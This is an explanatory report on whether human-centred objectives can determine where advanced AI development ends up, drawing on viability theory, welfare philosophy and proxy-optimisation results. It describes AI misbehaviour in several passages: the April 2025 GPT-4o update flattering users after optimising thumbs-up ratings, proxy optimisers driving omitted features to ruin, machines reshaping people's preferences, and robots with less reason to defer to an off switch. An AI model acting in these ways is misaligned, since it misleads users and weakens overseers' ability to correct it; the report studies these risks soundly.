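# Whether human-centred objectives can fix the end-state of advanced AI development

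## What it would mean for an objective to fix the end-state of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do work which otherwise requires human thought. Several large companies now want to build systems that far exceed human ability in every field, which they call superintelligence. These companies and the governments that regulate them often say that AI should serve people. Such an aim is human-centred, or anthropocentric, when those who hold it rank outcomes only by how they affect human beings. Would such an aim determine where AI development ends up, and would it keep the losses along the way within bounds? These questions apply to objectives in general, and people who manage lakes and fisheries have long worked on similar ones.

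### What developers and lawmakers want from AI

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". In its Charter, the company defines this as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Elsewhere, it describes the same term as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". These definitions differ, because a system might outperform people at most paid work and still be worse than them at other things. The mission also has some legal weight. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, a legal form that requires it to advance the mission.

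European Union lawmakers chose the word "human-centric" for their AI Act. The opening article, on the European Commission's *Article 1* page, aims to improve the internal market, promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI, support innovation, and strongly protect health, safety, fundamental rights and the environment. The preamble is simpler, with *Recital 6 Human-centric technology* describing AI as a tool for people, "with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being".

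*Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), written by the head of Microsoft's new superintelligence team, promises systems that always work in the service of people, stay within limits and keep humanity "at the top of the food chain".

Only OpenAI's sentence is clearly human-centred. The European lawmakers list the environment among the things to protect, and Suleyman also wants AI to protect nature. Neither makes clear whether nature counts for its own sake or because people need it, and only the second reading fits the strict definition. The two readings call for opposite decisions when a forest or fish stock is no longer useful to anybody.

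### Objectives, proxies and end-states

An objective is a way of ranking outcomes, together with somebody or something that acts on the ranking. Few of the things people care about can be measured directly, so in practice they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. User approval, which is easy to record, is a familiar proxy in AI. *What Success Might Look Like*, an essay on how people might stay in charge of superintelligent systems, warns that a system which learns only from what its user liked in the moment will plausibly become a flatterer. Because benefits may not show until years later, the essay proposes that other people review the system's actions long after the event.

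The end-state is the lasting condition of the world that a course of development settles into, whether or not anyone chose it. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the philosopher MacAskill (2026) warns that without a positive vision, the world will get whatever markets and geopolitics happen to produce. To fix the end-state, an objective must determine which end-states are acceptable and keep development heading for one of them.

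It matters a good deal whether a company or a machine holds the objective. OpenAI's mission belongs to a company and can't be programmed into a machine as it stands. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an objective for the machine itself. The AI agent computes a long-term total of human power, defined as people's ability to pursue diverse goals. The formula gives less weight to power that is unequal or at risk, and the agent maximises the total only "softly", meaning that it doesn't always aim for the highest possible score. Heitzig and Potham conclude that such an objective might be beneficial, and might be safer than one that aims at utility directly.

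Objectives at these two levels can differ. A company may sincerely want to benefit everyone and still train its system on approval ratings. Or each system may do just what its user asks, while the combined effect of all the requests is an outcome no user wanted. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill describes a range from a hammer, which is purely an extension of its owner's will, to an AI with goals wholly its own. Near the hammer end, the machine has no objective worth discussing, and everything depends on the people. *What Success Might Look Like* argues that developers should not try to build AI that "has" human values. Instead, the arrangement as a whole should deliver what people value, and the machines should have a different role in it, with values suited to that role. Evidence that a company means well is therefore weak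 evidence about its systems' objectives, and vice versa.

The stakes depend on how much AI does. Wiblin reported that by April 2026 hundreds of millions of people were turning to it on personal matters such as therapy, politics and how to treat others. MacAskill said one commercial system let him work out the mathematics of a philosophical theory, which he lacked the training to do himself. He expects people to hand over more of their decisions as their trust grows, so that the character of AI becomes in effect the character of most of the world's workforce. Suleyman claimed in late 2025 that a Microsoft system solved 85% of a medical journal's hardest diagnostic cases, against about 20% for the best doctors, though the 85% figure is the company's own.

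### Three tests

The literature has no agreed checklist for deciding whether an objective fixes an end-state. The three tests below, and their order, are a working device for this report.

The first requirement is determinacy, meaning that people can tell from the objective which end-states are acceptable. "Benefits all of humanity" rules out extinction and mass enslavement, but little else. More technical wording doesn't always help, because a criterion can be mathematically exact and still leave nearly everything open. In the discussion under MacAskill's essay, a reader proposed that markets without market failures would maximise social welfare. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that the theorem behind this idea guarantees only Pareto efficiency, a condition in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. A world with one delighted person and eight billion miserable ones can satisfy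 that condition.

The next test is whether the objective sets a limit on losses along the way. An instruction only to do good sets none, because a large enough gain can outweigh any loss. OpenAI partly sets one in its Charter, where it commits to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. The AI Act lists its aims in a purpose clause, but many of its operative provisions set limits by prohibiting some practices and imposing requirements on high-risk systems.

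Durability, meaning whether an objective keeps guiding events when there is money or power in ignoring it, is the hardest to judge in advance. Suleyman writes that because a superintelligence could keep improving itself, people will have to contain and align it "constantly, in perpetuity", and every laboratory and government will have to take part. He concedes that less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely, and that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer. OpenAI tried to build some durability into its Charter by promising to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to general intelligence first, typically one with a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI itself judges which rival deserves the help, and it does so when it has the most to lose by stepping aside. Another pressure, which no company controls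 alone, is selection among AI systems, in which the versions that spread fastest crowd out the rest.

An objective can pass one test and fail the others. For example, "Land as many fish as possible, year after year" is determinate but sets no limit. "Never let the lake turn green" sets a limit without specifying a state to reach.

### A target to maximise and a limit to keep

A target is a quantity to make as large as possible, so a large enough gain can offset any loss. A limit requires the state of the world x(t) to stay inside a set K of acceptable states at every time t, and no gain can make up for leaving K.

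Suppose a stock of N fish grows by 0.4N(1 − N/1000) fish a year. Growth is slow when there are few fish to breed, and slow again near 1,000, the most the water can feed. It is fastest at N = 500, where the stock adds 0.4 × 500 × 0.5 = 100 fish a year. A manager whose only instruction is to maximise the steady catch will therefore hold the stock at 500 and take 100 fish a year.

With that catch, the yearly change in the stock is 0.4N(1 − N/1000) − 100, which rearranges to −0.0004(N − 500)². A square is never negative, so the stock can never grow. If it starts above 500 it falls towards 500, and if it starts below 500 it falls to zero, though the decline is hard to notice at first. If disease cuts the stock to 450, it shrinks by one fish in the first year and by only a dozen or so in the first ten years, but thirty-five years after that no fish are left.

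Now let the manager take 84. The yearly change becomes −0.0004(N − 300)(N − 700), which is positive everywhere between 300 and 700. The stock settles at 700 and recovers from any level above 300. Other catches work out in the same way:

| Yearly catch | Stock settles at | Stock collapses from below | Sudden loss it can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 500 | none |
| 96 | 600 | 400 | up to 200 |
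| 84 | 700 | 300 | up to 400 |
| 64 | 800 | 200 | up to 600 |

The first reductions in the catch add the most safety, and giving up just 4% creates a cushion of 200. The cushion also protects against mistakes about the fish, such as overestimating their growth rate. If the rate is really 0.38 and not 0.4, the stock can never add more than 95 a year, so a catch of 100 wipes it out whatever its starting size. With a catch of 84, the stock would still survive and settle near 670.

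A manager who counted the fish perfectly and stopped fishing whenever the stock dropped below 500 could safely aim for a fixed catch of 100 a year. But that manager would be keeping a limit as well as pursuing a target, and the limit works only as well as the count, which is hard to get right with real fish. The example shows only that a target without a limit leaves no margin for error, which is a narrower claim than that maximising itself is at fault.

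### The states from which people can still keep the limit

In the fish example, a manager who wants to keep the stock above zero has to set a limit well above zero. With a catch of 84, a stock of 250 will eventually run out unless somebody changes the catch. In viability theory, a branch of mathematics that goes back to the work of Jean-Pierre Aubin, the set of states from which people can still keep within a limit indefinitely is called the viability kernel. For a catch of 84 the kernel is every stock of 300 or more, and for a catch of 100 it is every stock of 500 or more. A stock of 400 is in the first kernel but not the second, so the size of the stock alone doesn't show whether it will last.

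Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues (2021), in *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages*, apply the idea to a lake beside farmland. Two numbers describe the state: L, the phosphorus that flows in, and P, its concentration in the water. Farming needs L to be at least 0.1, and the lake stays clear only while P is no higher than 1.4. A committee of farmers and local officials can raise or lower L, but only gradually. In the worked case the concentration changes at the rate

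−0.7P + L + P⁸/(1 + P⁸).

The first term is phosphorus that settles or flows out, and the second is what the farms add. The last is phosphorus that the lake recycles, which climbs steeply as P approaches 1. Even with L at its minimum of 0.1, the total turns positive once P passes about 1.09, and the concentration then rises past 1.4 by itself. The real boundary is therefore well inside the official one, and even further inside when the inflow is high, because the committee needs time to reduce the inflow. Alvarez and colleagues mark a point on their diagram where the lake is still clear but even the strictest effort by the farmers comes too late.

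They list three options for a system outside the kernel: relax the limit, find stronger controls, or change the dynamics. The last is generally the hardest because it means altering the lake itself. They also draw a path inside the kernel along which inflow and concentration cycle within bounds forever, so an end-state can include continuing change.

AI researchers use the same mathematics on a small scale in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) starts from a set of failure states that the system must never visit and defines the kernel as the states from which it can always avoid them. It also identifies critical cases, in which the system is about to take an action that leads out of the kernel and has its last chance to choose a safe one instead. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026)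 builds the kernel by looking one step further ahead each time, and the set of safe states shrinks as the horizon lengthens. A check that looks ten steps ahead will therefore pass some states from which nothing can guarantee safety at step eleven. Judging AI development by whether the next few years look safe has the same weakness.

Much of this way of thinking carries over to AI development as a whole, but hardly any of the calculation does, because the lake can be described by an equation and no one has an equation they trust for the development of AI. Alvarez and colleagues suggest that people who disagree about how a system works can each keep their own model, provided the group stays within the states from which it can hold the limit whichever model is right. They call this set of states the guaranteed viability kernel. It is smaller than the kernel of any single model, so disagreement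 leaves the group less room for manoeuvre.

The mathematics doesn't determine the limit, either. Alvarez and colleagues assume that the committee has already negotiated which states of the lake are desirable. That choice rests on values as well as data, as *Viability Analysis of Management Frameworks for Fisheries* acknowledges for its own constraints on stock and harvest. People can also build their own interests into the limit. In *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models*, Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues (2009) worked out the kernel for hake and anchovy off Peru, requiring both that enough fish remain in the sea and that the boats land enough of them. A human-centred objective could naturally take this form, as a floor under human welfare rather than a sum to maximise, though somebody would still have to decide where to set the floor.

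### Naming no end-state at all

Perhaps nobody should try to name the end-state yet. MacAskill takes this view in the essay mentioned above, which his research group, Forethought, also published as *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is an intermediate society that is already on course for a future close to the best possible one, even if nobody can yet describe that future. He reasons that people can often recognise a good intermediate stage without knowing the destination, just as lost walkers do well to climb to higher ground and a teenager with no plans does well to get an education.

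MacAskill contrasts this with two other attitudes. Utopians design an ideal society and try to bring it about, but their record is poor, since each generation's utopia tends to look horrible to later ones. Protopians (Kevin Kelly's term, though Karl Popper had earlier written of piecemeal engineering) deal with the most urgent problem and then the next. MacAskill has more sympathy for them, but he expects superintelligence to bring many huge problems at once, and somebody will have to rank them. Fixing problems one by one doesn't settle whether AI should go faster, for the sake of cures and abundance, or slower, for the sake of security.

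A viatopia would have what MacAskill calls societal primary goods, which help a society whatever its goals: material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and very low catastrophic risk. It would also keep a wide range of futures possible, help people reflect on their values, let better arguments win over time, and be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn it. He calls the list provisional. In Wiblin's interview, he compared the project to the American Constitutional Convention, whose members locked in a way of making decisions without fixing the results.

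This looks like a viability kernel for civilisation, but the formal definition is looser. In a footnote, MacAskill defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, with "best feasible" set at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. On that definition, a society with equal chances of the best feasible future and a worthless one just qualifies. He presumably doesn't want that, since low catastrophic risk is on his list. For people who doubt that value can be quantified, he offers another wording, which requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. This wording is much better for capping losses because, unlike the first, it limits the probability of an astronomically bad outcome.

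A reader named David Mathers raised the main objection within a day. He asked why people who are bad at describing utopia would be any better at describing viatopia. If they are no better, the change of plan is useless or worse. The image of higher ground partly addresses this. Hardly any plan for the future goes better after a nuclear war, so one can favour low risk without knowing the destination. The answer is weaker for the items about deliberation. Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and he doubts that anything short of a universally convincing breakthrough in philosophical method would settle the matter. For that half of the list, MacAskill has moved the problem of determinacy from the end-state to the procedure without removing it.

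Criticisms of the "long reflection" also bear on viatopia. Ord and MacAskill proposed this earlier, related idea as a safe period in which humanity works out what is valuable before it does anything irreversible. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, objects that ordinary small changes add up to irreversible ones within decades. He argues that preventing them all would take what amounts to a world government, and that people might grow so used to a static world that they never ended it. MacAskill can fairly reply that a viatopia need not be a long reflection and that superintelligent help might make any reflection short. Felix Stocker's objection, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, is harder to answer. Removing the risk of nuclear war might require a global government or a single dominant power, and creating one is the sort of momentous decision that the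 waiting period was supposed to postpone. The steps taken to reach a viatopia may therefore settle much of what follows it.

The same choice comes up in the design of AI. *What Success Might Look Like* distinguishes three kinds of target. People specify a static target once, and the AI follows it for all time. With a semi-static target, people specify only a procedure, and the AI works out the goal by itself. With a fully dynamic target, people keep the power to change the AI's goals. The essay favours the dynamic kind, for a reason close to MacAskill's. If somebody later finds an excellent static target, people can still adopt it, but they could not replace a mistaken static target once it was set. Dynamic targets require permanent effort from people. In the essay's imagined future, the head of an AI company could stop trying, and the machines would run everything well without her for a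 long time. The essay concedes that the system would eventually fail if everyone in her position did the same.

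## Human welfare as the objective

Many people who want AI to serve humanity would say that it should improve human welfare. Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* contrasts this with the serenity of a Vermeer painting, which is good but not good *for* the painting. The entry quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that things are good or bad ultimately because of what they contribute to human life. Anyone who adopts Raz's principle has a human-centred objective in the strict sense. But they must decide what makes a life go well before they can use it to fix an end-state, and philosophers give three standard answers.

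### Three theories of welfare

Hedonists hold that welfare is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its duration and intensity, so his end-state is a world with as much long, intense pleasure as possible, whatever its source. The encyclopedia's test case is a choice between eighty years of rich human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster that feels one faint pleasure. By Bentham's measure, the oyster's life is better if it lasts long enough. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid such results by ranking pleasures by quality, so that no amount of animal pleasure equals the pleasure of reading Shakespeare. But someone then has to rank the pleasures, a task Mill gave to people who know both kinds, and critics doubt that his theory is still hedonism.

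Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants. Economists helped make this the dominant view because they can observe choices, whereas pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people. On this view, the end-state depends entirely on what people want.

Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. On this view, the end-state has to contain those things, even if a different world would please people more.

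In ordinary life the theories mostly favour the same policies. A cure for malaria makes people happier, gives them what they want and leaves them free to learn and make friends. The theories diverge when somebody can produce pleasure without friends, or give people new desires to order, and advanced AI might make both cheap. A disagreement that a health minister can ignore therefore matters a great deal for the end-state, as three imagined worlds show:

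| World | If welfare is pleasure | If welfare is satisfied desire | If welfare is a list of goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drug keeps everyone content forever | Close to ideal | Good if people want it, or come to want it | Poor, with little knowledge or friendship |
| A machine reshapes people to want what they already have | Good if it feels pleasant | Good by their new desires, often bad by their old ones | Depends on which goods they give up |
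| People live in comfort and decide nothing | Good | Good if they like it that way | Poor if autonomy is on the list |

The drugged world resembles Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its users any experience they value, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing it is an illusion. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things, not just experience doing them. Hedonists reply that this intuition may itself come from the search for pleasure. People who chase pleasure directly tend to miss it, so they find more of it by caring about novels for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it unsound to dismiss hedonism after a quick look at this one case. A hedonist objective for AI may lead to the drug, and some thoughtful people would accept that outcome.

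Desire theorists can explain what is wrong with the experience machine, since its user wanted to write a novel and hasn't written one. They have more trouble with a drug that Derek Parfit imagined. The drug is free, always available and gives no pleasure, but anyone who takes it wakes each morning with a very strong desire for more and suffers badly without it. If welfare is the total of satisfied desires, an addict satisfies 365 more of them a year, and an AI that maximised the total would hand out the drug.

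### Reshaped desires and comfortable dependence

Suppose the world satisfies six of a person's ten desires. A machine that maximises the satisfied share can raise it to 100% by meeting the other four or by getting rid of them, and getting rid of them may be much easier. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raises this danger for AI in general. He warns that a machine might subtly alter people's surroundings until their preferences become easier to satisfy, much as propaganda makes people comply with those in power. He also asks whether the machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035, or some average over time. Forbidding all changes to preferences would not work, because newborn babies don't have adult preferences and have to get them from somewhere.

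Desire theorists have revised their theory in several ways. One revision gives priority to desires about the shape of one's whole life, so that people who would rather not be addicts have a reason to refuse Parfit's drug. The encyclopedia's counterexample is an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. Offered work outside as a cook or a gardener, he stays, because he has no idea what either life is like. Another revision therefore counts only the desires that people would have if they knew all the facts. John Rawls's counterexample is a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is then the best life for her. If they are right, a machine that produced a billion such people, well informed and easy to please, would have done nothing wrong by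 this standard.

Comfortable people who decide nothing are a more likely result than drug addicts or grass-counters, because nobody has to intend that outcome. Russell describes a race of lotus eaters who grow weaker as machines take over running civilisation, as in E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*. He adds that well-designed machines might detect the problem and do less, so that people had to exert themselves. But exertion is tiring, and people might then choose to build slightly more helpful machines. The pressure for more help comes from the people the objective serves, so this is a failure of durability as well as of determinacy.

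A list that includes autonomy rules out such a world, at least in theory. Critics usually call lists elitist because whoever writes one is telling other people what is good for them. Some philosophers therefore favour a hybrid, in which a listed good benefits people only if they also enjoy it or want it. A hybrid excludes more end-states than any of the three plain theories, since it rules out both contentment without knowledge and knowledge that everyone hates. It comes closest to fixing a single end-state, but only for people who already agree on the list, which can only be drawn up through reflection and argument. The case for hedonism or desire theories also depends on reflection and argument, so none of the theories has an advantage there.

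### Whose welfare counts

The objective also needs a rule about whose lives to include. If one future holds 10 billion people with a welfare score of 80 each, and another holds 100 billion with a score of 10 each, an AI that maximised total welfare would choose the second (1,000 billion against 800 billion), while one that maximised average welfare would choose the first. If only people alive today count, the AI could use up the planet within their lifetimes. The philosopher David Benatar holds that existence is always bad on balance for the one who exists, so on his view the best number of future people is presumably zero.

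Another difficulty is deciding who counts as human. If people gradually replace parts of their bodies and minds, there may be no particular step at which their descendants stop being human. The objective could then either lapse at an arbitrary point or go on applying to creatures nobody today would recognise. Digital copies of people raise the same problem. If each copy counts as a person, the welfare of 100 billion copies of one contented mind in a data centre outweighs that of everybody on Earth. But if copies don't count, their owner can torment and delete them without reducing human welfare as the objective defines it. Both rules look dangerous, and neither follows from the meaning of "human".

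Theories of welfare do little to settle whose welfare should count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think one account of welfare fits every individual whose life can go well or badly, including other animals and perhaps AI systems. Restricting the objective to humans is therefore a further decision that needs its own defence.

Even among living adults, people disagree about whose wishes an AI should follow. *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the candidates: individual users, shareholders, the majority, the developers, or morality, if anyone could discover it. These conflict, and the essay finds problems with each. Majorities, for instance, have often oppressed minorities. Russell adds three more problems: how to weigh the wishes of evil people, how to compare how much two people care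 about something, and how to treat desires to have more than one's neighbours, which cannot all be satisfied.

### What the objective leaves out

Now suppose that people settle all this and try to write the result down for a machine. They will probably forget something. The argument that this could be disastrous has three premises:

1. The objective covers only some of the features of the world that people care about.
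2. The features compete for resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.
3. The machine optimises strongly, which means it goes on as long as any gain in a covered feature is possible, however small.

The machine will therefore take resources from the features outside the objective until none are left. Russell (2014) gave the best-known statement of this idea in *Of myths and moonshine*. He wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. The longer passage in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* also claims that any sufficiently capable system will try to acquire physical and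 computing resources, since these help with almost any task. This strengthens the second premise, because a machine that gathers resources leaves less for everything else.

A small example shows how large the damage can get. Suppose people need two things, in amounts a and b, where a + b = 100. The true value of the world is ln a + ln b, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of either thing is worth less the more of it there is. The machine's proxy covers only a.

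| a | b | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.0 |

If the world starts at (10, 90), the machine raises the value at first, and anyone who checked its work at (50, 50) would be pleased. By (90, 10) it has undone the whole gain. After that, every tenfold cut in b lowers the value by another 2.3 units, without limit as b approaches zero. Between the last two rows, a changes by less than a tenth of a percent, so the worst harm comes from the smallest improvements in the score, and a machine that stopped at a good enough score would avoid most of that harm.

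*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a formal version of the argument. In its model, the world has L features, all of which matter to some person, and physical limits force trade-offs between them. A robot receives a proxy objective that includes only J < L of the features, and it changes the world step by step to push the proxy towards its maximum. The paper first proves that if the world settles into a stable state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could reduce an omitted feature slightly and use the freed resources to raise an included one, so the world would not yet have settled.

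This need not be a disaster, and the main theorem gives the conditions under which it is. It requires that, for every level of value u, the set of possible states worth at least u to the person is compact, which here means that the set includes its own edges and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. In looser terms, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually lowers the value to u or below, however low u is, provided that an unmentioned feature can fall far enough. Conversely, where the compactness condition fails, a robot can maximise some incomplete proxy while the true value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

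The proof repeats the earlier argument. A compact set contains a state with the highest proxy score. The robot can always beat that score by taking a little more from an unmentioned feature, so the new state must lie outside the set, where every state is worth less than u.

The table above meets the condition if one measures a and b on a logarithmic scale. Neither can then rise above ln 100, and if their sum must stay above u, neither can fall very far. But an omission causes unlimited losses only when people cannot do without the thing left out. In other cases, it does limited harm or none. If the true value is a + b, every way of dividing the 100 is equally good, and leaving out b does no harm. If the true value is ln(1 + a) + ln(1 + b), the machine ends at (100, 0) with a value of 4.6, which is well below the maximum of 7.9 but is the lowest that any division of the 100 can give.

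The theorem also describes where optimisation eventually leads without specifying when. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only the first two in the proxy because the others are hard to measure. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls, and the same happens whichever two features the designers choose. Early success with a proxy is therefore weak evidence that further optimisation is safe.

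These objections count against bad proxies for welfare, since welfare itself omits nothing that matters to people. But a complete account of welfare is hard to give. Hedonists need only one variable and by their own standard leave nothing out, but they have to accept the drug. List theorists can reject the drug, but their list has to be complete, as Aristotle already required of any account of happiness. If they forget one good, a strong optimiser will sacrifice it for the rest. Even a complete human-centred objective leaves out whatever doesn't affect human welfare, including most animal suffering.

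### The flattering update to GPT-4o

An omitted variable caused problems for OpenAI in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

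During training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this GPT-4o update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

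OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged flattery, so the company had the right aim, but its checks before release failed. A small group of users liked the model in a trial, but a trial that measures approval cannot expose a model that is too good at winning it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, and OpenAI released the update anyway because the numbers were good.

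The case is suggestive evidence for the omitted-variable argument. It confirms that a sensible company can leave out something it cares about, and that increasing the proxy can then reduce what the proxy was meant to represent. It doesn't show that losses grow without limit, since OpenAI reversed the change within days. The company also couldn't say how much of the effect came from the buttons, and it published no measurement of harm to users. Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for flattery before each release, let volunteers try some models early, and block a launch over bad behaviour even when user trials look good. These changes are useful, but none tracks how users' lives go over the following months or years, which an objective of human welfare would require.

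### Periodic correction and hard limits

OpenAI noticed the problem and changed course. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse this remedy, in which a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot could destroy a huge amount of some feature the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes, so the person's only safe choice would be to switch it off at once.

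The result improves if the robot is efficient, meaning that it never wastes resources and takes from one feature only to add to another. The person should then name the features where an extra unit of resources would currently add the most value. At (10, 90) in the example above, that means a. The robot raises a, and the person stops it when the two features matter equally, at (50, 50). If the robot moves 10 units between checks, the person can stop it exactly there. If it moves 45, the world is close to that point at the first check, at (55, 45), but there is no b left by the second.

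Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require that the robot change the world slowly compared with people's reactions, and that it not interfere with their ability to correct it. GPT-4o met both conditions, since the flaw was visible within two days and the old version could be restored. A system that acted faster than anyone could review it, or whose effects took decades to appear, would not meet them. Periodic correction therefore helps with the limit test as long as the conditions hold, but durability depends on people continuing to check.

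Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that leaves every unmentioned feature exactly as it was, which is the idea behind low-impact objectives. If the person also updates the proxy regularly, naming the most and least important features each time, the world converges on the best possible state without the person having to describe it in advance. This would make the end-state much more determinate, but the robot would have to hold constant a large set of features that nobody has listed for it, and they expect such a robot to be hard to build.

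A hard limit requires less of the machine. If it may never let b fall below 10, it stops at (90, 10) with a value of 6.8, and if the floor is 40, it stops at (60, 40) with 7.8, almost the best possible. The floor removes one of the theorem's conditions, that an omitted feature can fall far enough, even if the proxy stays as crude as before. Somebody still has to know that b matters, and a list of limits can be as incomplete as a list of goals. A related proposal, non-Archimedean utility, appears in the title of *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). Under such a utility, no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another, so the limit is part of the objective. Neither a hard limit nor a non-Archimedean utility helps with determinacy.

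### Machines that keep asking

Russell's own solution is to stop giving machines a fixed objective. He argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that people can't necessarily put their values into words, so machines should respond to those values whatever they turn out to be. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) restates his three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Because the machine takes into account that it may have missed something, it has a reason to be careful and to ask.

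*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) considers a robot that aims at human welfare and can go ahead with an action, do nothing, or let a human decide. Suppose the robot believes that the action would be worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Going ahead is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. A human who knows what she wants will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so the robot does best by leaving the off switch alone and letting her decide, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average.

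The result assumes that the human is fairly rational and that the robot is uncertain. In the example, if the human makes the wrong decision in a fraction e of cases, deferring to her is worth 8 − 12e, which falls below 4 once she is wrong more than a third of the time. If the robot becomes 95% sure that the action is good, the threshold drops to about one mistake in ten. A robot that has learned a lot about people therefore has less reason to defer to them, unless they also make fewer mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* warns that building a robot on the three principles does not guarantee that people will be able to control it.

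Russell also reports that, under certain assumptions, a machine of this kind never leaves people worse off on average, and that it will generally avoid changing things whose value it doesn't know. This caution helps with the limit test because it protects features that nobody remembered to mention. He acknowledges difficulties as well. The machine needs a good model of human error before it can learn much from human behaviour, because if it took people to be perfectly rational, it would conclude that the loser of a chess game had wanted to lose.

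The proposal does less to fix the end-state than it might seem. An objective of realising human preferences is a desire theory of welfare, so it faces the same problem cases of the monk and the grass-counter, and the same question of which year's human to serve. Uncertainty also cannot prevent preferences from changing while the machine learns them. Russell's lotus eaters would have got what they preferred even if the machines had asked them at every step.

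### When people lack the concepts

All these remedies rely on people being able to recognise what they want when they see it. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks what happens when they can't. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them. He takes the humans' compliance for granted and asks whether the ants could give any instructions that they ought to be satisfied with. His answers take the form of seven short memoirs by the ants' servants.

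In the first memoir, the humans do only what ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. When a disease wipes out whole colonies, they have no idea what to do, because nobody told them to study diseases. Next the ants reward the humans for killing anteaters and let them choose the methods. The humans build vast anteater farms and release the animals next to ant colonies for the satisfaction of killing them. The humans are maximising a proxy, as with the thumbs-up button. People can see afterwards what was wrong with a flattering chatbot, but no one could explain an anteater farm to an ant, so periodic correction is of little use when the ants can't tell what needs correcting.

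Several memoirs describe tighter controls. When the humans may only inform the ants, they can report where food is, but they can't explain infection, and a fungus kills the colonies. When they may take only actions an ant would recognise, they lead sick ants away from the nest but may not develop a fungicide. Each control prevents the farms and most of the good the humans could have done.

The sixth memoir sets hard limits: the Ant Hill is sacred and nobody may alter it, but otherwise the humans can do as they see fit. They fill Mars and then other planets with laboratories devoted to protecting one species on one planet from every conceivable danger. The ants lose nothing that they know of. Conitzer thinks some people would find this acceptable, though the ants might have liked to live on other planets too, in slightly different hills. The objective caps the ants' losses but leaves nearly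 all of the end-state to others.

The last memoir matches Russell's proposal. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to establish what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. Its members decide that some ants would probably like to travel near the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster, and they argue about how to interpret the evidence. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that understood spaceships would no longer be much like an ant. If the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, that choice would reflect the humans' idea of what is good for ants.

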